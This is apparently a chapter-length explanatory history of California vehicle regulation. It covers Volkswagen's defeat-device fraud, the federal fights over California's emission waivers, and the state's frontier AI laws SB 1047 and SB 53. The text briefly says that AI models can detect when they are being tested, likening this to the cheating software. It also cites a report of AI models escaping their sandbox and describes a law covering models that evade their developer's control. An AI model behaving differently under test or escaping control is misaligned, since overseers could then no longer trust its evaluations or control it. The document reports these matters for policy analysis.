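CARB knew far more about exhaust than about batteries, yet it approved Volkswagen's diesel cars for seven model years without noticing that they were illegal. Starting with the 2009 models, the cars had software that ran the pollution controls fully only during official tests. Researchers from West Virginia University measured the excess pollution in 2013. CARB then pressed Volkswagen for an explanation for more than a year before the company gave a true one in September 2015.

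### How software can beat a certification test

Manufacturers do much of the certification testing themselves. They submit their results to the regulator, and the EPA repeats the tests on some of the cars at its Michigan laboratory, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018). Volkswagen needed approval from both the EPA and CARB, according to the court document *Information*.

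During a test, the car runs on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that simulates the resistance of a road. The driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds, which lasts 1,874 seconds in the main federal test, while equipment collects the exhaust in bags for analysis. The schedule is public, so any laboratory can repeat the test and manufacturers know how their cars will be driven. The EPA started with one such test in 1972 and later expanded to five, adding hard acceleration, hot weather and cold weather to better match real driving.

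According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen's engineers realized that they could not design a diesel that would both meet the US limit on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers. They wrote software that recognized the published driving schedules used in emissions tests and switched the car into a clean "dyno mode". On the road, the car ran in "street mode" and emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit.

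Around 2012, parts began to fail in some of the cars, and the engineers suspected that dyno mode was straining the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that cars started in street mode and switched only when they detected a test. They also had it check the angle of the steering wheel, since a car tested on rollers is not steered. Volkswagen added these changes to cars already on the road through software updates and told regulators that the updates would improve durability and emissions.

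Carmakers may use software that adjusts pollution controls, for example to protect the engine, but they must disclose it. Software that weakens the controls in normal driving, outside a few legal exceptions, is a "defeat device". The disclosure rule does little to stop a company that is willing to lie, and Volkswagen had broken it before. In 1974 the EPA accused the company of hiding two such devices on about 25,000 cars. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) reports that Volkswagen settled for $120,000, or less than $5 a car.

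### The West Virginia study

European researchers had found diesel cars emitting four to seven times the European limits on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted to use cars built for the stricter American market to show European lawmakers that diesels could do better. It was not looking for fraud. West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000. Its team had planned to work near campus and in Florida, but went to Southern California to find suitable cars and could use CARB's laboratory in El Monte while there.

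Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) did not name the three cars in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, but later identified them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW. Two came from rental agencies and one from a private owner. The Jetta had a trap that stored nitrogen oxides until a burst of extra fuel cleared them. The Passat and the BMW sprayed a urea solution into the exhaust to break down the nitrogen oxides.

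The researchers measured the exhaust with a portable system made by the Japanese company Horiba. The equipment and two people added just over 300 kilograms to each Volkswagen. To check the system, the researchers ran it alongside CARB's instruments while the Passat was on the dynamometer. The average nitrogen oxide readings differed by less than 20 percent, which was too little to explain what they found on the road.

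The table divides each car's average nitrogen oxide emissions by the federal limit, 0.043 grams per kilometer.

| Test | Jetta | Passat | BMW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, Ontario to Los Angeles | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| City, Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Hills, Ontario to Mount Baldy | 35 | 16 | 10 |
| City, San Diego | 34 | 16 | Not tested |
| City, San Francisco | Not tested | 19 | 1.2 |
| Main federal test, CARB laboratory | 0.5 | 0.4 | Not tested |

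The Los Angeles city route closely follows the roads on which the main federal test was based. The Jetta emitted 23 times the limit on that route, but half the limit in the laboratory test. The road test should have been easier because the engine was warm, whereas the laboratory test included a cold start.

The researchers also drove the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, nearly 4,000 kilometers. Its nitrogen oxide emissions averaged six times the limit, although they met the limit on flat stretches with cruise control on.

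The BMW's emissions were close to the limit everywhere except in the hills, where they were ten times the limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* (2016) took the BMW's results as a sign that Volkswagen's problem was not technical feasibility. That is probably right for city driving, though the BMW was a larger vehicle with a larger engine.

Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested that the Passat's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might be saving urea so that owners had to refill the tank less often. None of the cars showed a fault code, and the researchers took the good laboratory results as further confirmation that the two Volkswagens were "operating as intended". They also warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars.

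### How CARB got an admission

The university team presented its results in March 2014. CARB, in coordination with the EPA, then asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions about why its cars polluted so much more on the road, and tested the cars itself. Volkswagen employees had decided to disclose as little as possible, according to the Justice Department, and answered with data and presentations that pointed to innocent mechanical problems.

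In December 2014 Volkswagen offered to recall the cars and update their software. CARB and the EPA allowed the recall, but CARB warned that it would test the repaired cars and require another recall if the fix failed. CARB described what happened next in a letter to Volkswagen dated September 18, 2015.

CARB began the retests in May 2015. It ran a repaired 2012 car through the certification tests and measured its emissions on the road with portable equipment. The update had reduced emissions somewhat, but they were still far too high on the road, and the car now failed some of the certification tests. CARB's engineers then designed a test that repeated one phase of the main federal test on the dynamometer. The car injected more urea at the start, but too little to stop nitrogen oxides from rising as the test went on. The catalyst was hot enough to work, so a cold catalyst could not explain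 the rise.

CARB gave Volkswagen the results on July 8. None of the technical causes the company suggested could account for them, and CARB and the EPA made clear that they would not certify the company's 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation. On September 3 Volkswagen admitted to staff from both agencies that the cars had a defeat device. The agencies announced the violations on September 18.

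CARB then turned to Volkswagen's larger diesels. It screened a 2016 Audi A6 and a 2014 Volkswagen Touareg using new tests as well as the standard ones (California Air Resources Board, 2015). In November the EPA alleged that the company's 3.0-liter engines also had a defeat device and emitted up to nine times the limit. In January 2016 CARB rejected Volkswagen's plan to repair its 2-liter diesels (*Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*).

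### What Volkswagen paid

| Date | Settlement | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | 2.0-liter cars: $10 billion for buybacks, $4.7 billion to offset pollution and support zero-emission vehicles | $14.7 billion |
| December 2016 | 3.0-liter cars | $1 billion |
| January 2017 | Criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion | $4.3 billion |

The total of about $20 billion comes to roughly $34,000 for each of the 590,000 cars, which is more than the $26,665 list price of a 2015 diesel Jetta. Volkswagen also pleaded guilty to three felonies.

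California received about $423 million of the nearly $3 billion for offsetting pollution. That was 14 percent, close to its share of the affected 2.0-liter cars. It received a much larger share, 40 percent, of the $2 billion that Volkswagen agreed to invest in zero-emission vehicles, mostly in charging stations. The settlement reserved $800 million of this for California and required CARB to approve the spending plans. The larger share at least partly reflected the state's market for electric cars, which was much larger than other states', rather than CARB's role in uncovering the cheating. The money supported the technology that California's mandate had been promoting since 1990.

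### Who deserves the credit

*US EPA issues Volkswagen with a warning* reports that when the case became public, CARB's executive officer, Richard Corey, credited "dogged detective work in the lab" for Volkswagen's admission. A presentation from West Virginia University (2019) divides the credit among the ICCT, which initiated the work, the university, which investigated, and CARB, which "carried the torch". It adds that "serendipity played a major role", which is fair because the ICCT had set out to show that American diesels were clean.

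CARB's part was still essential. The university had found an anomaly and listed possible harmless explanations for it, but it had no power to make Volkswagen respond, and its $69,000 budget could not have covered another year of testing. CARB had engineers who could check each explanation and design a new test when the standard tests were inconclusive.

But CARB and the EPA had also certified these cars year after year. The EPA told its inspector general that diesels were too small a part of the market to merit extra oversight, that Volkswagen had concealed the software, and that it had relied entirely on the standard tests. Outside experts agreed that there had been no clear warning sign. The regulators deserve slightly more blame than this suggests, because the EPA had warned carmakers about defeat devices in 1972 and had caught several companies using them since. Regulators also already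 required on-road checks with portable equipment for heavy trucks, but not for cars.

CARB also needed a reason to distrust the standard test before its laboratory, which the state had been building up since the 1960s, became useful against Volkswagen. The Jetta and the Passat had passed the main federal test in that laboratory in 2013, on equipment meant for certification.

It is hard to know whether the EPA would have caught Volkswagen without CARB. The EPA had its own laboratory and the same power to refuse certification, but it had given diesels a low priority. A second regulator that could run its own tests at least gave the public another chance of catching the fraud. CARB also gained a great deal from working with the EPA. On its own, CARB could have kept the 2016 diesels out of only California and the states that follow its standards. The EPA could stop sales nationwide, and federal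 prosecutors obtained the guilty plea.

### The powers that mattered

Anyone could obtain the cars. The researchers rented two of their three test cars and borrowed the third, so they did not need a carmaker's permission and Volkswagen could not prepare special vehicles for them. CARB could also test the cars that customers were driving.

In the laboratory, CARB could change one test condition at a time. A road test can show that a car pollutes too much, but hills, traffic and weather all affect the result, so the manufacturer can dispute it. CARB removed most of the grounds for dispute by repeating the same stretch of driving on a dynamometer.

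CARB's control over sales probably forced Volkswagen to confess. The company had put up with questions and unfavorable test results for well over a year, but it confessed within two months of receiving CARB's final results, when it could not sell its next model year without an explanation. CARB has this control over sales because of its federal exemption.

The case also showed that a fixed test is unreliable when the product can recognize it, a problem that now arises with AI models that detect signs of being tested. Making the official emissions tests more realistic had not prevented the cheating, because Volkswagen's software recognized the published driving schedules. In September 2015 the EPA told manufacturers that it might test any car under any conditions that could reasonably be expected in normal use. CARB announced similar plans in its *Statement by CARB regarding enhanced testing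 of modern light-duty diesel engines*.

The EPA's new checks include altered versions of the standard tests and road tests with portable equipment. Based on the results, the agency soon accused Fiat Chrysler of using a defeat device in its diesel Jeeps and Ram trucks. The standard tests remain because manufacturers need a fixed target to design for and regulators need results they can compare. Volkswagen's 2017 settlement required it to start testing its own cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had been used to catch it.

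## Greenhouse gas standards and the fight over revoking waivers, 2002 to 2026

For decades, administrations of both parties approved California's waiver requests, and the arguments were fairly technical, about catalysts, lead time and cost. That changed after California started to regulate greenhouse gases. Since 2008 the EPA has refused one waiver and later granted it, and has withdrawn part of another and later restored it. Each reversal followed a change of party in the White House. In 2025 Congress canceled three waivers by law, which is much harder to undo than an EPA decision.

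### The Pavley law and the refusal of 2008

In July 2002 Governor Gray Davis signed a law ordering CARB to reduce greenhouse gases from passenger vehicles. It is known as the Pavley law, after Fran Pavley, the Democratic legislator who wrote it. CARB's standards covered carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and hydrofluorocarbons, which leak from air conditioners. They started with 2009 models for large manufacturers and 2016 models for smaller ones, according to a 2026 opinion by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*.

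A catalytic converter can't remove carbon dioxide, so the main way to emit less of it is to burn less fuel. Burning a gallon of gasoline produces about 8,887 grams of carbon dioxide, so a car that emits 250 grams per mile gets about 35.5 miles per gallon. Carmakers therefore argued, as they had about hybrids, that California was really setting fuel economy standards, which only the federal government may do. Federal judges in Vermont and California rejected the argument in 2007. The same year, the Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act.

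California asked for a waiver in December 2005. Stephen Johnson, who ran the EPA under President George W. Bush, announced in December 2007 that he would refuse it, and published his reasons in March 2008. This is the only California waiver request the EPA has denied in full.

Johnson relied on the requirement that California need its standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions". He argued that Congress had created the exemption for smog, a local problem, whereas greenhouse gas concentrations are much the same over Los Angeles as over Ohio and hardly depend on what Californians drive. For these gases, he dropped the EPA's usual broad reading of the requirement and asked whether California needed these particular standards. He also considered warming's effects in California and concluded that they did not differ enough from the effects elsewhere.

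The first part of this is sound physics, but it does not settle the second part. Ozone forms faster in hot weather, so a warmer climate worsens California's smog, which was already the worst in the country.

The dispute did not yet follow party lines. By then California had a Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, and his administration sued the Republican administration in Washington over the refusal.

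### The national program of 2009 to 2012

Within a week of taking office, President Obama asked the EPA to reconsider the waiver, and the agency granted it in July 2009. The EPA put the burden of proof back on the opponents and found they had not shown why the effects of climate change on ozone, water supplies, wildfires and the coast fell short of compelling and extraordinary conditions. Oil industry trade groups had predicted an "enormous regulatory burden" that would drive manufacturing overseas.

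By then the White House had negotiated a settlement. The federal government would set greenhouse gas and fuel economy standards for 2012 to 2016 models that would roughly match California's by the 2016 model year, at an average of 250 grams of carbon dioxide per mile. CARB would treat any car that met the federal standards as meeting its own, and carmakers would drop their lawsuits. The carmakers were in a poor position to refuse, since General Motors and Chrysler depended on federal rescue money. They also got a single national standard, which they had wanted since the 1960s.

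A second round in 2012 extended the arrangement to 2025 models. California adopted its Advanced Clean Cars program the same year, combining limits on smog and greenhouse gases with its electric car quota. The program was designed to cut carbon dioxide from new cars by 34 percent between model years 2016 and 2025. It also raised the distance over which a car had to keep meeting the smog limits from 120,000 to 150,000 miles. The EPA granted a waiver in January 2013.

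California used the threat of a second standard to get a stricter national one, as it had with low-emission cars in the 1990s. But it tied its greenhouse gas program to federal standards that a later administration could weaken.

### The 2019 withdrawal and the carmakers' agreements

In August 2018 the EPA under President Trump proposed to withdraw the parts of the 2013 waiver that covered greenhouse gases and electric cars, and it did so in September 2019. The agency returned to Johnson's view that climate change was not a problem particular to California, and the Transportation Department added that fuel economy law preempted the state's rules anyway. California objected that the EPA had no power to withdraw a waiver at all. Section 209 sets out how the EPA grants a waiver but has no provision for withdrawing one.

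Two months before the withdrawal, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced a deal with California, and Volvo joined them later. The companies promised to reduce greenhouse gas emissions from their new cars nationwide by 3.7 percent a year through the 2026 model year. The federal standards that followed in 2020 required 1.5 percent a year. Over five years, the agreements would cut new-car emissions by about 17 percent, and the federal rules would cut them by about 7 percent.

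The carmakers had reasons to volunteer for the stricter limit. They had already spent money updating their models, demand for electric cars was growing, and they had no assurance that the federal rollback would outlast the administration. The agreements were contracts, so they did not depend on a waiver the way regulations do. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into the first four companies and closed it in early 2020 without bringing a case.

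General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler instead supported the federal government in court. General Motors changed sides within weeks of the 2020 election, and the other two followed early in 2021. The industry seems to have cared more about being able to predict the rules than about which government set them.

The EPA restored the waiver in March 2022. It questioned whether it had been entitled to reopen a decision so many years later, and whether it had properly considered California's environmental conditions in 2019. Ohio and the fuel producers then brought the challenges that led to the Supreme Court's *Diamond* ruling. The fuel producers' case went back to the D.C. Circuit, which has repeatedly put it on hold while the EPA considers steps that might make a ruling unnecessary.

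### How Congress canceled three waivers

On February 14, 2025, EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin announced in the Oval Office that the agency would send three of California's waivers to Congress as "rules". One was for Advanced Clean Cars II, which would phase out sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. Another was for Advanced Clean Trucks, which would require zero-emission models to make up 40 to 75 percent of new truck sales by 2035, depending on truck type. The third was for tighter limits on nitrogen oxides from heavy trucks and engines.

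Zeldin used the word "rules" because of the Congressional Review Act (CRA). This 1996 law requires agencies to report new rules to Congress, which then generally has 60 days to pass a resolution canceling them. The CRA limits Senate debate on such a resolution to ten hours, so opponents cannot filibuster it, and it can pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. Project 2025, a 2023 policy guide from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had recommended using the CRA against "quasi-regulatory actions."

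The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which advises Congress on what the CRA covers, had concluded in 2023 that a California waiver was not a rule. It repeated its reasoning in March 2025. A rule sets general policy for the future, while an order settles a particular case. For example, a zoning code would be a rule, and a permit to build one house would be an order. A waiver is an order because it gives one state permission to enforce one set of standards. Even if a waiver were a rule, the CRA would not cover it, because the act excludes rules of "particular applicability", meaning those addressed to a specific party.

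The EPA had long agreed, explaining in 2009 that a waiver directly determines only California's rights and that any effect on carmakers or other states comes from other laws. The oil industry's trade groups relied on the same view at the time. The EPA also stated in its notices for the three waivers that the CRA did not apply. When the GAO asked why it had changed its position, the agency gave no explanation.

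The other side's argument rests on a waiver's effects. Unlike a house permit, a waiver decides what companies can sell in California and, in practice, in the states that copy it. Wanting Congress to have a say in decisions of this size is reasonable, and Congress could always have had one by passing an ordinary bill. The dispute was about whether its majority could avoid the Senate's 60-vote threshold.

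The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's procedures, agreed with the GAO. The House passed the resolutions anyway, on April 30 and May 1. Several Republican senators were reluctant to overrule the parliamentarian, so Majority Leader John Thune had the Senate adopt a general interpretation of the CRA. Under that interpretation, the fast procedure applied to any resolution that met the act's formal requirements, regardless of the GAO's view of the underlying agency decision. The Senate then passed all three resolutions by slim majorities, and President Trump signed them on June 12, 2025.

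*US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for the repeal. Carmakers argued that they could not reach the 35 percent requirement for 2026 models, especially in adopting states where electric cars sold far less well than in California. Their argument was reasonable for those states, though saved credits would have made the requirement considerably easier to meet in the first years. The administration made a broader argument about consumer choice, which a January 2025 executive order had cited in calling for an end to the "electric vehicle mandate," including state waivers that limited sales of gasoline cars. Some Democrats also supported the repeal, with 35 in the House voting to cancel the waiver for cars.

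### Why this is harder to reverse than a denial

| Federal action | Instrument | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of the greenhouse gas waiver, March 2008 | EPA decision | EPA decision, July 2009 |
| Partial withdrawal of the 2013 waiver, September 2019 | EPA regulation | EPA decision, March 2022 |
| Cancellation of three waivers, June 2025 | Resolutions of Congress, signed by the president | Needs a new law or a court ruling |

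After a repeal under the Congressional Review Act, the agency may not reissue the rule in "substantially the same form" or issue a new one that is substantially the same, unless a later law specifically authorizes it. A future EPA would therefore need a new act of Congress before it could approve Advanced Clean Cars II. The Senate voted to cancel the waiver by simple majority, but restoring it would probably take 60 votes.

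The CRA does not define "substantially the same". Suppose CARB proposed that 80 percent of new cars be zero-emission by 2038, instead of 100 percent by 2035. CARB could argue that the target, date and cost were all different. Carmakers could reply that it was still a rising quota for electric cars. The EPA would have to decide which side was right before approving the request, and the loser would sue. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia warned that even standards with a "passing resemblance" to canceled ones could face long litigation.

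A sympathetic EPA might argue that the bar applies only to rules and that a waiver is an order. Opponents would answer that Congress had treated these waivers as rules and that the agency must now do the same. Either argument might succeed, so a company planning its 2032 models could not safely rely on either.

### The emergency rules and the older standards

After the repeal, CARB could no longer enforce Advanced Clean Cars II, which had replaced the state's older standards from the 2026 model year. The agency still needed standards for certifying new models, so in September 2025 it adopted emergency rules that brought back the older ones, whose waivers Congress had left in place.

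The older standards stop getting stricter with 2025 models but stay in force at that level indefinitely. *Why the EPA Is Attacking California’s Clean Car Standards (Again)* (Reichmuth, 2026) describes them as a possible backstop against dirtier cars. Reichmuth works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which supports California's rules, but the federal government evidently also thought the older standards mattered. In March 2026 it sued California to stop the state from enforcing them, and in May the state asked the court to dismiss the case.

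### The truck makers' case

California had also prepared for the loss of its authority over trucks by signing a contract, the Clean Truck Partnership, with the largest truck manufacturers and their trade association in 2023. The deal gave the companies more flexibility in meeting emissions requirements, according to the California Air Resources Board's *CARB and truck and engine manufacturers announce unprecedented partnership*. In return, they promised to meet California's standards even if someone challenged the state's authority to set them.

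The promise broke down after the repeal. On August 7, 2025, the Justice Department told three of the companies to "cease-and-desist" from complying with the partnership, which it called illegal, Transport Topics reported. The same month, Daimler, International, Paccar and Volvo, which made 99.9 percent of the heaviest trucks sold in the United States in 2024, sued CARB. If they stopped complying, as the federal government had told them to, California might punish them.

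CARB told the court that the companies did not need an injunction, but a few days before the ruling it sued them in state court for breaking the agreement. Nieves (2025), in *Federal judge blocks Calif. from enforcing zero-emission truck sales deal*, reported that Judge Dena Coggins, a Biden appointee, thought the lawsuit undermined CARB's argument. On October 31 she barred the state from enforcing the agreement while the case continued. She found "serious questions" about whether federal law preempts the agreement but did not find that it does, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Blocked From Enforcing Clean Truck Emissions Deal* (2025). She refused to block several CARB regulations and rejected the companies' free speech claim, according to Inside EPA's *Court Grants Industry Bid To Block CARB Enforcement Of Clean Truck Pact* (2025).

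The federal government had already joined the case on the truck makers' side when Coggins ruled. In the spring of 2026, both sides asked for judgment without a trial. The state argues that Congress's resolutions were unlawful and that the truck standards should therefore still take effect, according to Law360's *Daimler Truck North America LLC et al v. CA Air Resources Board*.

The 2019 agreements lasted because the carmakers still wanted them after the EPA withdrew the waiver. But when California tried to hold unwilling companies to a similar promise, it had to ask a court to enforce emission standards that Congress had just stopped it from enforcing. Section 209 bars states from attempting to enforce such standards without a waiver, and putting them in a contract may not avoid that bar.

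### The states' case in Oakland

California and ten other states sued in the federal court for northern California on the day Trump signed the resolutions. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*, they argue that the EPA's relabeling of the waivers was a pretext, that Congress had never before used the CRA outside its intended scope, and that the resolutions violate the separation of powers and the rights of the states. They want the court to declare the resolutions unlawful and undo the relabeling.

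The states are probably right that a waiver is not a rule, but both houses passed the resolutions and the president signed them, as with any federal law. The Constitution lets each chamber set its own procedures, and courts are reluctant to strike down a law because the Senate took a procedural shortcut. The Congressional Review Act also bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it. The states therefore need a constitutional objection to what the resolutions do, and Congress can presumably withdraw by statute the authority it granted that way.

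The court has spent much of its time deciding who may take part in the case. In December 2025 it rejected requests by Texas and several trade groups to defend the resolutions. In July 2026 the appeals court ruled that three groups representing carmakers and dealers had a right to join, and told the lower court to reconsider six others. The case was still pending in November 2026 (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*).

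### Six more waivers

On June 12, 2026, a year after the signing, the EPA sent Congress four more waiver decisions. Three were the 2009 greenhouse gas waiver, the 2013 Advanced Clean Cars waiver and its restoration in 2022. The fourth covered small engines, such as those in lawn mowers, leaf blowers and chain saws. Earlier administrations had never submitted these waivers as rules, so the EPA treated the review period as starting only when it submitted them, even for the 2009 waiver (Guillén, 2026, *EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw*). In July the EPA added two waivers for ships at berth and harbor craft.

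If this method works, hardly any waiver would be too old for Congress to cancel. The other party could also use it, by having an agency relabel an old drilling permit or pipeline approval and send it to a friendly Congress.

California sued in Washington, D.C., where the case went to Judge Beryl Howell. According to *Judge mulls California challenge to Trump’s air waiver rollback* (Guillén, 2026), she worried at the August 19 hearing that agencies could decide "willy-nilly" what counted as a rule, but she also doubted whether the CRA's clause barring judicial review allowed her to hear the case. The EPA argued that deciding whether something is a rule that must go to Congress is plainly a "determination" under the CRA.

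Howell ruled for California on September 2 (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit*, 2026). She avoided the clause by separating two steps that the EPA insisted were one. Sending a report to Congress is an action under the CRA, and no court can review it. But the CRA's definition of a rule comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions. Reclassifying an order as a rule is therefore an action under that law, which allows review.

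She also had to find an injury that a court could remedy. The most likely harm was that Congress would cancel the waivers, but she accepted that she could not tell Congress what to do, so she relied on two others. First, a waiver is a kind of license, which entitles California to a warning and a chance to correct any problem before the EPA starts to withdraw it. California would have no such right if the waiver were a rule. Second, California was having to spend money on replacement plans, because it counts on these standards to meet federal air quality requirements and can lose federal highway money if it misses them.

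The EPA barely defended the position that the waivers were rules before Howell. It said it had only sent a report and had not reclassified anything, although its press release announced that it had "determined" each waiver to be a rule. Howell called this "Orwellian doublethink". She answered the claim that the waivers had national effects by saying that a class action is still a court case even when it affects many people, and that only a minority of states follow California.

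She ordered the EPA to stop reclassifying California's waivers and to restore its earlier position as far as it could. The order did not withdraw the reports from Congress, where members had already introduced more than a dozen resolutions. The Senate had expected to vote in September but did not, and by early November it had effectively run out of time under its rules, according to Shepardson. The ruling may have contributed to the Senate's failure to vote, but it was already unclear in June whether the resolutions had enough support.

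On November 4 Thune and other senior Republican senators asked an appeals court to overturn the decision. They argue that Howell usurped Congress's authority over its internal rules despite an express ban on judicial review. The argument is serious because in *Mullin v. Doe*, decided earlier in 2026, the Supreme Court read the word "determination" broadly in an immigration law that also barred review. Howell distinguished that law because its bar covered any determination "with respect to" its subject, a broader phrase than the CRA's "under this chapter". An appeals court could easily find the difference too slight to matter. Even if it does, the senators would need votes, and Democrats had won the midterm elections on November 3.

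### What happens without federal greenhouse gas limits

Earlier in 2026 the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and with it all federal greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. If Congress also canceled California's older waivers, carmakers would face no such limits anywhere in the country, provided that section 209 still preempts state standards when no federal ones exist.

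The federal ban on state vehicle emissions standards appears to apply even to pollutants the EPA doesn't regulate, because it covers "any standard relating to the control of emissions" without requiring a federal standard for the same pollutant. In the 1970s, nobody would have concluded that Ohio could limit a pollutant merely because the EPA had not yet done so.

But there is a respectable argument that if the Clean Air Act gives the EPA no authority over greenhouse gases from cars, it doesn't forbid states to regulate them either. Congress barred state standards to protect a federal program, and here there would be no program to protect. On this view, neither California nor any other state would need a waiver. Carmakers could then face different greenhouse gas standards in different states, the outcome they lobbied against in 1967, though they would still have the fuel economy law as a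 separate defense.

The withdrawal also affects any new waiver request. California could easily show that its greenhouse gas standards were at least as protective as federal ones, since there would be no federal ones. But its standards must also be consistent with section 202(a), the provision under which the EPA regulates vehicles. If the EPA interprets that provision as not covering greenhouse gases, it could claim that California's limits on them are inconsistent with the provision.

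### How secure the exemption is

Congress has not amended Section 209 during these disputes, and California still holds dozens of waivers. The exemption has worked fairly well against a hostile president acting alone. The 2008 denial lasted about 16 months and the 2019 withdrawal about two and a half years. During the withdrawal, five carmakers voluntarily kept to stricter limits.

The exemption gives much less protection against a president and a congressional majority acting together. California has no constitutional right to set vehicle standards. For most of the exemption's history, revoking it would have required 60 Senate votes, so supporters could reasonably treat it as permanent. The Senate's 2025 interpretation of the Congressional Review Act removed that obstacle for individual waivers. Unless a court intervenes, California's authority over any given standard now depends on whether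 opponents can get 51 Senate votes, or 50 plus the vice president's.

Carmakers' views of a standard probably affect those votes more than the legal arguments. In 2019 the industry was divided, and California found partners among the carmakers. By 2025 the state was demanding a much faster change, in its own market and in a dozen others, and large carmakers that might have defended a milder rule asked Congress to cancel this one. CARB has always set standards that industry said it couldn't meet, and it used to have time to find out whether industry was right. Congress voted to cancel Advanced Clean Cars II before the rule's first model year was over.

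Even unsuccessful attacks can weaken California's standards. CARB's chair, Lauren Sanchez, complained in June 2026 that the federal actions "create market uncertainty", as Guillén reported. Carmakers choose their models years in advance, and a standard that may disappear after the next election gives them little reason to invest early. A technology-forcing standard depends on that investment, so California can lose much of the benefit of its exemption even if the statute doesn't change.

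## California's frontier AI laws and the bodies that run them

California passed a safety law for frontier AI developers, SB 53, in 2025 and two laws on AI auditing in 2026. The work is divided among an emergency office, the attorney general, the technology department and the agency that oversees the state's internal operations. CARB can set an emissions limit, test a car against it and keep the car off the market until it passes. None of the four bodies has comparable power over AI models, so developers don't need the state's approval to release one. In 2024 the legislature passed a bill to create something closer to a specialist regulator, but the governor vetoed it.

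### SB 1047 and its board

SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have made frontier developers determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure. It would also have required yearly outside audits and a "kill switch" for shutting a model down, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. According to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), critics objected to the shutdown requirements, to new liability for harm caused by AI, and to a rule that cloud computing companies check their customers' identities.

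SB 1047 would also have created a Board of Frontier Models. State regulations under the bill could not have taken effect without the board's approval, according to the text on LegiPlex, a bill-tracking site. CARB's board also approves rules, but it has a laboratory and a large technical staff. SB 1047 would have relied on companies' own assessments and on auditors the companies hired. In that respect, the new board would have been more like CARB's small 1960 predecessor, though even that board decided which devices passed.

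Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom about the bill and called the risks it was meant to address "hypothetical". OpenAI's leaders also opposed it. Newsom gave a different reason in his veto message, writing that covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The objection is reasonable, since a smaller model could also be dangerous, but it applies equally to SB 53, which also covers only the largest models. The two bills differ more in how much they require of companies.

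Newsom also convened a group of AI researchers to advise on what the state should do instead. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), called its approach "trust but verify". Because companies hold much of the expertise, the state would trust them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and others would check their claims. According to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025), the group's March 2025 draft recommended independent third-party evaluations of models, risk disclosure by companies, whistleblower protections, and an assessment of whether the state needed a system for learning about harmful models.

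SB 53, enacted in 2025, adopted most of the items on this list. An earlier version also required third-party audits of some AI systems, but legislators dropped that requirement before passing the bill. California therefore put off most of the verification and relies largely on trusting developers.

### What SB 53 requires of companies

The law has two tiers, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. The lower tier covers every developer above the threshold of 10^26 operations, including one that has only begun training. Later training counts toward the total, so a company that used 9 × 10^25 operations at first and 2 × 10^25 on later improvements would be covered, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The upper tier covers large frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large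 developers.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers harm from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count toward the $1 billion damage threshold.

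Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. The framework has to explain how the company decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, what it does about them, and how it guards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. But the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures, as a California Assembly analysis of the bill noted.

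The law gives companies some reason to promise less, because the state can fine them for breaking their promises. If a company promises to withhold any model that scores above a certain level on a test of weapons knowledge, the state can fine it for releasing one. A competitor that promises only to take such results into account has promised almost nothing that it could break. A comparable emissions law would require carmakers to publish their own exhaust limits and meet them.

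SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework, for example by removing a safety commitment, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. KQED reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain dangers, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies.

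Whenever large developers release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, if at all. They can redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

They must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This is one of the more useful parts of the law, because a company may use a model internally well before the public sees it. An unreleased model that reaches the internet could do a lot of harm to people outside the company, unlike a prototype car on a private track.

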